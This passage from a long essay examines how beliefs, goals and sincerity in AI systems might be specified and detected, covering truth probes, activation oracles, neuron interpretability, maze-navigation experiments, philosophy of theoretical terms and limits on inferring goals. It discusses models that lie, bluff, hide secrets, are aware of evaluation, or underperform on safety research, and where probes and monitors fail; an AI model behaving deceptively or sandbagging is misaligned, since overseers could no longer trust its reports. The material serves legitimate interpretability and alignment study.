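| Paris is in Spain | (0.1, 0.7, 0.6) | 0.2 − 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.7 | does not believe |
| Staakess is in Marbate | (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) | 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1 | believes |

This rule is more exact than Jackson's rule for recognising a mother, because two engineers with the same network and the same w will always agree on the verdict. They could still disagree about whether the rule recognises beliefs, because w comes from statements that people have labelled by whether they are true, not by whether the network believes them. The engineers need the linking assumption to get from "the activations look like those for true statements" to "the network believes this".

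In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to make this classification from a language model's activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a simpler method the same year. They averaged the activations for many true statements and subtracted the average for many false ones. The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations that points from falsehood towards truth.

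The last row of the example shows a weakness of probes with only two classes. Staakess and Marbate don't exist, so the network can't have learned anything about them, but the rule still has to put the statement on one side of the threshold. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, many of them about invented things. Even when allowed to abstain, the older probes often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false.

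Their own method trains separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither" and combines the results. It classified statements more accurately and transferred better from one subject to another. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth does not imply a high score for falsehood.

An engineer checking for sincerity would want the third class. A model that asserts that Staakess is in Marbate is bluffing, whereas one that asserts that Paris is in Spain is probably lying. Both violate the requirement, but the rule in the table misses the bluff. However, the new detectors might be recognising strange spellings rather than a lack of belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that the invented statements need further validation and suggest using real events from after a model's training. They also note that a label can match the facts but not the network's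 beliefs. "Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a network that has never come across Bissau has no belief about it.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, before anyone calls it a belief.

One proposed condition is accuracy, which means that on questions where the network ought to know the answer, the beliefs read from its internal representations should mostly match the facts. Individual beliefs can be false, but interpretation has to start by assuming that most are true, just as someone learning a stranger's language from scratch has to assume that the stranger is usually right about whether it is raining. The test uses settled statements, such as which country a city is in. It would exclude a direction that tracks what is true in some fictional world, which might be consistent but would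 give wrong answers about real cities such as Paris. It can't exclude a direction that tracks what most Westerners believe, because most Westerners are right on settled questions.

Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with each other. They should not show a network believing both a sentence and its negation, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Testers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, a network should not be read as believing both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd, though nobody knows which is correct. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to Azaria and Mitchell's data, the accuracy of the probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes may have been detecting whether a sentence resembles a familiar fact, since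 "Paris is not the capital of France" resembles one almost as closely as "Paris is the capital of France" does.

Testing for coherence could in principle also reveal that a direction tracks majority opinion. If 60% of people believe A and 60% believe B, as few as 20% may believe both, so a majority can accept each statement but reject the claim that both are true. But this happens only on questions that divide people, which test sets exclude. Coherence alone is also too weak to identify beliefs, since many other properties of sentences are just as consistent.

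A representation is uniform if it works the same way across subjects, so a probe trained on cities should also work on medicines. This rules out a direction that tracks something peculiar to cities, such as whether a place name often occurs near a country's name. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction could differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that they ask for uniformity partly for convenience, since a network could track the truth differently in different subjects. But the sincerity requirement covers every statement p, and it is hard to see how a rule without uniformity could cover statements that nobody has labelled.

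The last standard, use, requires the network to act on the representation as it would act on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy walk. Researchers could then push the activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. A probe that reads information the network never uses would fail this test.

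Checking how a network uses a direction in its activations may also be the best hope of excluding one that tracks what people say rather than what the network believes. Editing such a direction should change the model's predictions about what people will say but not its advice about the rain. However, nobody knows in general what a network would do with a changed belief, because that depends on its goals. A helpful model and a deceptive one both do better with accurate beliefs but act on them differently.

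### Whether changing a reading changes what the network does

Board games give the clearest results on whether a network uses its representations, because the rules determine how a belief about the board should affect the choice of move. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on Othello moves and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they edited the activations so that a black piece read as white, the network chose moves that suited the edited board.

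The evidence is less clear for facts about the world. After researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also began to advise flying to Rome to see the tower. But it did not continue the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which a person who believed the tower was in Rome would be able to do.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested their directions on unfinished sentences such as "The city of Riga is in". They shifted the activations at the last word along each direction and measured how much more this affected the correct ending than a random one. In standardised units, the effect was 0.44 for their own "true" direction and 0.16 for the difference of averages. An older probe's direction scored 0.41, even though the probe classified statements less accurately and transferred poorly. So a direction can influence a network's output without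 being a good guide to its beliefs.

In these tests, the model's only action was to produce the next word. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests gpt-oss-20b on a navigation task, in which it had to walk to a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, drawn as text. The researchers tried to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from activations recorded before it began reasoning. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe of the kind in the formula above got only 39.1% of squares right, while a probe with a hidden layer got 75.7%. The activations therefore held information about the grid that a weighted sum could not extract.

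They then worked out the best move on the reconstructed grid, which matched the model's actual move 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% on average would have been correct on the reconstructed one, as if the model were acting sensibly on an inaccurate picture of the grid. This is decent evidence, but some of the agreement is probably luck, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid are often equally good. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstruction did.

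Editing the model's activations gave weaker evidence for the reconstruction. Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with others from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions the probes had used for the reconstruction, had no effect on the moves. The replacement worked only when it was made in all layers at once, and only at the words of the grid itself or the word just before the answer. This is probably because the model can use the grid in its prompt directly, so it did not need the copy that the probes decoded.

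Okcu and colleagues measured how well the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs in a single 9-by-9 maze with a key and a locked door. They recorded 200 runs, with 3,194 decisions in total. One set of probes estimated where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Inferred values for each position then gave the best move under those estimates. Okcu and colleagues define the belief-action gap as the expected value the model loses by not making that move.

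Suppose a probe gives a 70% chance that the agent is at A and a 30% chance that it is at B. Going up is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, while going right is worth 0 from A and 2 from B. Going up is then worth 0.7 on average and going right 0.6, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.1 from the better action. If it knew where it was, it could get 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 on average. That is 0.6 more than going up gives without this knowledge, and Okcu and colleagues report this value of knowing the position separately.

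| Averages over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty in the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become vaguer. The probes placed the agent within one step of its true location 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after, on positions they had not seen in training. The better fit therefore didn't come from more precise beliefs about the maze. The exact size of the gap between moves and beliefs means little, because it also depends on the inferred values, which predicted fewer than half of the model's moves.

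The strongest effects came from editing the written reasoning. Okcu and colleagues inserted the claim that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the model's preferred move every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was at least 0.95. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. Pushing the activations towards a chosen move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a push in a random direction. Replacing the activations for the last 12 words of reasoning raised the success rate to at most 20.8%. These results show that an engineer can't assume a network uses information in the same place where it is easy to read. However, the edits targeted the choice of move and not the belief about the maze, so they don't show that the decoded belief was unused.

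### Beliefs that differ from the written reasoning

The written reasoning has a strong influence, but it can lag behind the model's choice, so it isn't always the better place to look for beliefs. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, the model's preferred move usually stopped changing about halfway through the text, and nearly always before the text named a decision. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found something similar in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On easy recall questions, a probe could read the final answer from the activations long before a monitor could tell it from the written reasoning. On hard science questions, the models seemed to work the answer out as they wrote. Passages in which the reasoning reversed itself occurred almost only in responses where the probe's reading also shifted a lot.

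Boppana and colleagues use the word "belief" for what their probe reads. This is reasonable for an exam question, because the models had no evident reason to give an answer they thought was wrong. But if a model was about to lie, a probe trained to predict its final answer would correctly predict the lie. To check sincerity, an engineer would need a probe that detects what the model takes to be true even when its answer is different.

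### Tools that answer in words

Researchers must train a separate ordinary probe for each question about a model's activations, but they can put different questions to an activation oracle in plain English. Karvonen and colleagues make an oracle by further training a copy of a language model. They record activations from the original model, add them to the copy's own activations at placeholder positions in a prompt, and put a question after the placeholders. They train each copy on about a million examples to describe the instructions behind a conversation, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words before or after those whose activations were recorded.

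None of this training involved models with secrets. Even so, an oracle named the secret word in the guessing game 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, researchers trained models on facts about invented people, such as a favourite food, then gave oracles the activations from a sentence that contained only the person's name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The oracles weren't just reconstructing the text, because the sentence didn't contain the facts.

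An engineer could try a new designation, under which Believes(p) holds when the oracle answers yes to "Does the model believe p?" *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a rule much like this to test whether a model believes it is being evaluated or is in real use. It puts the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. But the recognition rule now contains the mental term itself. Karvonen and colleagues' training examples include questions about whether a statement is true, but no examples record what a model believed. The oracle's interpretation of "believe" depends on how it has learned to use the word.

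Oracles also make many mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues warn that theirs often guess when they have little information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves the training and still finds frequent hallucinations, though asking the same question repeatedly gives some idea of how uncertain an answer is. Asking the oracle how sure it is may not help, because *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's activations can carry a signal of uncertainty that its stated confidence does not reflect. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. The activations may therefore still contain a belief that p when an oracle reports none.

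A newer design, the natural language autoencoder, does not need question-and-answer examples. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that one language model writes a description of some activations, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that description. A description that leaves out too much should give a poor reconstruction. But the descriptions include false claims about the text the original model read, and further training did not make these false claims rarer. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that everything in the description is true.

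### Which parts of the network to read

If each part of a network had a fixed meaning, an engineer could read it much like a named variable in ordinary software. The neuron, a single unit that computes one activation, is the obvious part to examine first, but early results were discouraging. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

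Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to re-express activations as a short list of "features" from a very large set. Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, and amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge constantly. But Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that enthusiasm had faded by 2025. Different teams found different features in the same model, and a feature for "God" might activate on text unrelated to religion.

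In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread neurons such as the one that responds to both cats and cars. According to Cammarata, that neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, which is why it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames. Cammarata separated each neuron's positive and negative activations in the language model Qwen3-32B and called them poles. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reported a preliminary estimate that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

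Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata also returned to an older model, GPT-2 XL, and found one main meaning for about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons, whereas an automated method in 2023 had made sense of only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that such before-and-after figures aren't directly comparable.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also support the return to neurons. They show in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can trace a model's computations through neurons as sparsely as through autoencoder features. They use this finding to build a tool that traces circuits, the groups of connected neurons that cause a particular output.

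Using neurons instead of autoencoder features would help with designations because neurons belong to the network itself. Two engineers who train separate autoencoders on the same network may end up with different features, but they start with the same neurons. Still, this doesn't bring them much closer to beliefs. A neuron that responds to pointed shapes gives an engineer a concept, and Chalmers's questions about the proposition and the attitude remain. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, worries that a neuron with a familiar function might do something quite different in combination with others, so a label for its main function could leave out the part that matters.

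Researchers have made some progress in detecting propositions. Chalmers describes probes by Feng and colleagues that pick out names and countries in a short text, then use a further signal in the activations to match each name to its country. They can recover "Greg lives in Italy" where a simpler probe would find only "Greg" and "Italy". The method works for a few fixed types of statement.

### Goals and intentions

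Researchers have had the most success with beliefs about simple facts, where they can look up the labels for training a probe. For example, they can find Riga's location in an atlas. They have no similar reference for a network's goals, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing to goals without independent information about them.

One way to get that information is to train a goal into a model deliberately. The makers of the guessing-game models knew what they had trained each model to do, so they could mark the oracle's answers right or wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also tested models trained to give bad advice on one subject, such as risky investments. Given the difference between a model's activations before and after that training, an oracle helped an automated auditor identify the subject. The auditor generally did not report that anything was wrong with the model, but there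 may have been little more to find, since most of these models behaved normally outside that subject. In both tests, a single, narrow round of training had produced the behaviour. A goal that emerged from a model's whole training might be much harder to read.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans, which are closer to intentions. From activations at the end of the model's reasoning, they predicted its next move 66.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. From activations before the reasoning, they predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of runs, against 0.1% for guessing. They trained the decoder on the moves the model went on to make, so it identifies upcoming actions but not their purpose. Their reconstructed map also doesn't show what the agent is trying to do. It represents a belief about where the goal square is, and it could look the same for an agent trying to avoid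 that square.

The model sometimes seemed to pursue something besides its assigned goal. When the researchers left a key in a maze with no door to unlock, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They inferred this from its movements and did not locate a desire for the key in its activations.

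Intention is even harder to identify because a system can represent an outcome without intending it. In the medical leaflet example, both systems expect some patients to misunderstand the short version, but only one intends them to. A probe for that expectation would give the same reading for both systems.

Access to activations might still improve on Ward and colleagues' test, which relied on sentences added to the prompt. If a researcher could edit the model's belief directly, making it certain that the misunderstanding would occur whichever leaflet it wrote, they could check whether it still shortened the leaflet. But the edit would have to change the representation that the model uses to decide what to write, and in the grid experiments most edits to activations had little or no effect on what the model did.

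## The view that belief and intention are theoretical terms fixed by their role

Some philosophers of science think that "belief" and "intention" are theoretical terms, like "electron". A theory gives such a word a role, and the word refers to whatever fills that role. "Electron" gets its meaning from a theory that links electrons to electric charge, to atoms and to the marks they leave on instruments. Physicists have never had a recognition rule for electrons like the one Jackson wanted for mothers, since nobody can pick out an electron by looking. If these philosophers are right about "belief" and "intention", it was a mistake to try to tie each word separately to an entry in a program, a pattern of choices or a direction in a network's activations.

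### Lewis's method

The philosopher David Lewis explained the idea with a detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). A detective tells a household that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they follow the story. If they later learn that it is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

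Lewis had set out the general method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). It has four steps:

1. Write the theory as one long sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ], where t₁ to tₙ are the new terms. Speakers must already understand all the other words, the old terms, but these needn't describe anything observable.
2. Replace each new term with a variable, which gives T[x₁, …, xₙ]. Any things that make this true, taken in order, are a realization of the theory.
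3. State that there are such things: *there exist x₁, …, xₙ such that T[x₁, …, xₙ]*. This is called the Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, and it has the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the original theory.
4. Define t₁ to tₙ as the things that realize the theory, provided that there is only one realization.

If nothing comes close to fitting the theory, the new terms refer to nothing. This happened to "phlogiston", the name for a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The terms also refer to nothing if the theory has two realizations, because any choice between them would be arbitrary. Lewis allows for small mistakes. If Y went to the attic at 11:37 and the detective said 11:17, the names still refer to the three people who best fit the story, as long as they fit it well enough and nobody else fits it equally well.

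For mental terms, the theory consists of platitudes that everyone knows about how perception, mental states and behaviour affect each other, and most but not all of these have to be true. Lewis admits that nobody introduced "belief" to explain people's behaviour in the way the detective introduced "X". He hypothesises that the word now means what it would have meant if somebody had.

### A theory in three sentences

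A very small theory of belief and intention might read:

1. When a system gets good evidence that p, this tends to make it believe p.
2. A system's beliefs and intentions tend to make it act in ways that would bring about what it intends if its beliefs were true.
3. When a system comes to believe that an outcome will happen whatever it does, this tends to make it stop intending that outcome.

The new terms are "believe" and "intend", while the rest, such as "evidence", "act" and "make", are old. Lewis treats belief as a single relation between a believer and a proposition, much as temperature relates an object to a number, so the theory needs only two variables. Its Ramsey sentence states that there are relations X and Y for which all three sentences are true when X replaces believing and Y replaces intending. If only one pair of relations fits, X is belief and Y is intention.

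The garden agent had an entry "raining", which it used only to answer its owner, and an entry *w3* from a second sensor, which it used to close the windows. Suppose it also has an entry *g*, for keeping the room dry, which it deletes when it detects that someone has locked the storm shutters. Rain produces both "raining" and *w3*, so both fit the first sentence, but only *w3* combines with *g* to make the agent close the windows. On this theory, *w3* is the agent's belief that it is raining, whatever the programmer called it, and *g* is an intention.

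We can add a fourth platitude, that systems tend to report what they believe when someone asks. The entry *w3* doesn't fit this one, because the agent answers from "raining", but "raining" still doesn't fit the second. Each candidate therefore fails one of the four platitudes. If the platitudes carry equal weight, the two candidates fit equally well, so "believes that it is raining" refers to nothing in this agent. That seems reasonable for a program that tells its owner one thing and acts on another, though an engineer who gave more weight to action than to speech would still choose *w3*.

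Lewis later described the wider task as working out what an imaginary man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Chalmers takes this as a model for interpreting AI systems, and contrasts it with Donald Davidson's version, in which the interpreter knows only Karl's behaviour. Chalmers also suspects that "belief" and "desire" are too crude for AI systems and that researchers will have to refine them. In Lewis's terms, networks might only nearly realize the everyday theory. Goldstein and Levinstein check language models against conditions that resemble parts of a role, including that internal states carry information about the world, help to cause the output and support familiar patterns of reasoning. They argue that language models meet all of these conditions, but leave open whether the models have stable enough dispositions to act.

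### Axioms in a specification

An engineer who accepted this view would write the three sentences into the specification as axioms for Believes and Intends, without giving either term a recognition rule. The axioms belong with the assertions in E because they describe how the system is, while the sincerity requirement stays in R because it describes what the customer wants.

Mixing the two would be a serious error, as one of Lewis's examples shows. Suppose the theory includes, as an indispensable part, the platitude that nobody believes they are in pain unless they are. Then nobody can mistakenly believe they are in pain. If the state that usually counts as the belief occurred without the state that usually counts as the pain, the person would have no mental states at all, because nothing in them would fit the theory. Similarly, if an engineer made "whenever the system asserts p, it believes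 p" an indispensable axiom, no system could be insincere, because a system that lied would count as having no beliefs.

The engineer also has to decide what happens if nothing in the system realizes the axioms. The logic Lewis uses lets one count every simple statement containing a term that refers to nothing as false. A system with no beliefs or intentions would then violate the sincerity requirement as soon as it asserted anything, but it would automatically satisfy "the system never intends to deceive". A specification that bans an intention should therefore require separately that something in the system realize the axioms.

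### Terms that apply only under test

In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), Rudolf Carnap proposed a more gradual way to introduce a term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, by then he no longer thought that every scientific statement could be faithfully translated into a basic language of experience.

Carnap's example is "soluble in water". It is tempting to define a soluble thing as one that dissolves whenever someone puts it in water. But take a wooden match that burnt up yesterday without ever touching water. There was no occasion on which someone put it in water and it failed to dissolve, so by this definition it was soluble. Carnap used a reduction sentence instead:

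*if someone puts x in water at time t, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves at t*

This leaves it undecided whether the match was soluble. Scientists can settle some of these cases by adding laws, for example that two things made of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Since other pieces of wood don't dissolve, the match was insoluble.

For a system that plans lorry routes, a specification might contain two reduction sentences:

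*if a tester asks whether the bridge is safe, then Believes(safe) if and only if the system answers yes*

*if a tester requests a route and the shortest one crosses the bridge, then Believes(safe) if and only if the system's route crosses it*

Either sentence alone is a convention about how to use a word and makes no claim about the system. Together they imply that, whenever a tester runs both tests, the system answers yes if and only if its route crosses the bridge. This is a factual claim, and it would be false if the system sent a lorry over the bridge while telling the driver to avoid it. The engineer would then have to withdraw or qualify one of the sentences, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

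The sincerity requirement covers every assertion, but testers will examine few of them. A law like the one about substances could help. If two copies of a network with the same weights and input text have the same beliefs, a tester could copy the system just after it calls the bridge safe and give the route request to the copy.

### Construct validity

Psychologists had a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which they could not identify with any one measurement. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that a trait gets its meaning from a nomological network, the system of laws that connect it to other traits and to observable behaviour. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores match what these laws predict for the trait.

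They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt the students' thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The scores have almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which counts against ambition. Together, these results make anxiety the better interpretation, although no single result establishes it.

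A specification could treat a belief reading the same way. Besides the axioms, it would list what the reading should correlate with, such as the system's bets and plans, and what it should not, such as a sentence's length or how often it appears in print. Each of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief representations could supply an entry on this list.

The specification could also replace the linking assumption with a range. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with creativity, understood as independent of knowledge. If a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16% of the variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, they tentatively put creativity's share at 0.60² = 36% or more. The share then lies between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but more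 informative than declaring the test valid.

In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use nomological networks to quantify construct validity. As a result, he concludes, the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Jackson's objection

Jackson would probably see fixing a term by its role as an elaborate way of leaving it undesignated. Readers could then defend any false sentence about belief by reinterpreting "belief".

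Suppose a system tells a driver that a bridge is unsafe but sends the lorry over it anyway. A reviewer might decide that "believes" refers to what the system would say on reflection, so the system still passes as sincere. If it then gives different answers in English and French, the reviewer might decide that it has a separate set of beliefs for each language, and it passes again. Jackson accepts that this reinterpretation must stop somewhere, but only when the reviewer reaches a formal contradiction or has stretched the word "believes" beyond what anyone could find credible.

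Papineau (1996) raises the related difficulty that there seems to be no clear line between the assumptions in a theory that define a term and those that only use it to describe the world. A reviewer who reinterprets "believes" can therefore claim to be clarifying its definition, and that claim is hard to disprove.

Defenders of the view reply that this is hard to do when a term has several independent indicators. Carnap notes that one can measure an electric current by the heat in the wire, the deflection of a magnetic needle, or the amount of silver or hydrogen it separates out of a liquid. If the needle's reading conflicts with the other three measurements, redefining "current" to fit the needle creates three new conflicts. Or suppose four indicators of belief each give a yes or no for 100 statements. A reviewer who can reinterpret "believes" for each statement can match any one indicator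 completely, but no reinterpretation will make the 300 answers from the other three agree with it.

The reply works only if the indicators could have given conflicting results. Asking the same question in four wordings adds little evidence, because a system that wanted to mislead could give the same false answer each time. A spoken answer, a bet and a route plan are a better combination, especially if the system has no reason to coordinate them. The engineer must also state in advance what each indicator should show, because all three axioms contain "tends to", which allows so many exceptions that almost no result would refute them.

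Engineers must sometimes revise a theory after a failed prediction. Cronbach and Meehl allow this but require the researcher to test the revised theory on new data, which prevents the reviewer from adjusting the word's meaning indefinitely to fit the same cases. They also insist that everyone who uses a test accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist counts only physical attacks as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that validates a test for the second may discredit it for the first.

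Part of Jackson's demand still applies even when the reply succeeds. Lewis's method assumes that speakers already understand the old terms, so a specification still has to provide designations for "evidence", "asserts" and "acts". If the reviewer could reinterpret those terms too, the indicators would not constrain anything.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman found a different fault in theories of this kind while criticising Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning roughly that we know there are relations with a certain pattern but not what those relations are.

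Newman replied that such knowledge amounts to very little if any set of pairs counts as a relation. For example, someone might claim that some relation holds from a first thing to a second and from the second to a third, and in no other case. A saucer, a bishop and the Moon satisfy this claim, because the set containing just the pairs (saucer, bishop) and (bishop, Moon) counts as a relation. Any other three objects would satisfy it too, so we learn from the claim only that there are at least three things.

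The theory of belief rules out systems whose conduct doesn't fit its old terms, but it may put almost no limits on what is inside the systems that do fit. Suppose a network passes through four internal states, and its conduct fits the theory if it believes that it is raining in the first two and not in the last two. Whatever those states are like, a set containing just the first two exists, so something has the right pattern to be the belief. Any network with the same conduct and enough distinct states would also have such a set. The view would then be hard to distinguish from the view that conduct alone settles what a system believes.

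The usual reply limits which relations may fill a role. One limit is causal, and Lewis's answer to a similar argument suggests how it would work. In 1967 the philosopher John Winnie proved that scientific theories cannot have a unique realization. Lewis accepted the proof but objected that it allowed some old terms to change their meaning when applied to unobserved things. "Bigger than", for example, could mean one thing for tables and another for atoms. If "make" keeps its ordinary causal meaning inside the network, the first two states count as a belief that it is raining only if evidence of rain causes them and they help cause the action. Researchers can check whether they help cause the action by forcing the network from the third state into the first and watching what it does.

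This excludes states that have no effects, but not artificial groupings of states that do. If the first state and the second each make the network close the windows, then being in one or the other also makes it close them, even if the two have nothing else in common. Lewis later argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that words refer to the natural ones where possible. Having a certain mass is a natural property, but being either a saucer or the Moon is not.

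Natural properties are easier to identify in physics than in a neural network. In 1970, Lewis gave the example of a machine described only by how its unnamed states respond to inputs. He thought a full account of its mechanism should identify those states, because only positions, momenta, currents and voltages affect the output of an ordinary electromechanical machine. Researchers already have a full account of a network in this sense, since they can read every activation. But one can describe any grouping of the network's states in terms of activations, however contrived, so requiring such a description excludes nothing. Recent results on mappings between networks and algorithms show how much this freedom allows. An engineer who relies on roles therefore has to specify, alongside the axioms, which groupings of activations may count as states, and researchers still disagree about whether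 those should be neurons, directions or something else.

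## Does the evidence pick out a single belief or goal?

An engineer who puts "belief" or "goal" into a specification wants the word to refer to one thing in the system. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if no two values of it would produce the same data. If a system's beliefs are not identifiable, two testers with the same evidence can disagree about what it believes, and no observation could prove either of them wrong. Singh took this as a reason to keep mental terms out of standards. On Lewis's account, if two things fit a term equally well, the term refers to nothing. People who want to define beliefs by behaviour, or find them in activations, therefore need the evidence to pick out a single candidate. Several theorems limit how far it can do so, though some of them assume much of what they conclude.

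### One policy, many goals

Suppose a purchasing agent always buys from the cheapest supplier. The obvious explanation is that it wants to save money and is good at it. Another is that it wants to spend as much as possible and is consistently bad at it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the problem exact. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which settles what the agent does in each situation. A planner and a reward together explain the agent's behaviour if

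*p(R) = π*

Now let −R be the reward function with every sign reversed, and let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

*(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π*

so this pair explains the behaviour equally well. In the purchasing example, R could be minus the price in pounds.

| Supplier | Price | R | −R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £80 | −80 | 80 |
| B | £100 | −100 | 100 |
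| C | £120 | −120 | 120 |

If R gives cheaper suppliers a higher reward and supplier A is the cheapest, a rational planner that maximizes R and an anti-rational planner that minimizes −R both choose supplier A. Testers can't distinguish these two pairs of planner and reward by changing the prices, because both always predict that the system will choose the cheapest supplier.

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and how its environment works, but they assume nothing about the planner, so the observer still can't identify the reward function.

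When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Adding a few instructions that flip the two signs turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), so the shortest programs for the two pairs are nearly equal in length.

Simplicity may even favour bad explanations. Anyone who has a pair can compute the policy from it with very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A pair with no goal and a planner that always produces π is barely more complex than π, so it is close to the minimum. This argument assumes a programming language in which steps like flipping a sign are short, which isn't true of every possible language. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture, though fairly persuasively, that the explanation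 people would find reasonable is more complex than these bad ones. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and a realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine.

Interpretationists easily dismiss the anti-rational buyer by assuming that the system is rational. That assumption helps less when a system is only partly rational. Either an aim or a mere habit of giving up could explain why the model underperformed on safety research, and any record of its work fits both explanations if we assume the habit made it give up wherever it underperformed.

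Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about one another's motives, so they seem to share many of these assumptions. It is much less clear whether the same assumptions suit a neural network.

### An honest agent and one that predicts its evaluator

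Developers could try asking a system what it believes and training it to answer honestly. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem formally with causal influence diagrams, the graphs of decisions and utilities that Ward and colleagues had used to define intention.

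They use one diagram, M\*, for the environment as it is and another, Mᴬ, for the environment as the agent takes it to be. Someone asks the agent for the value of a variable Y, and the agent observes o. The answer y is honest if

*Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′, with probabilities taken from Mᴬ*

An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. This is looser than the sincerity requirement. If the agent puts the chance of sun at 40%, rain at 35% and fog at 25%, "sun" is honest even though the agent thinks it is probably not sunny.

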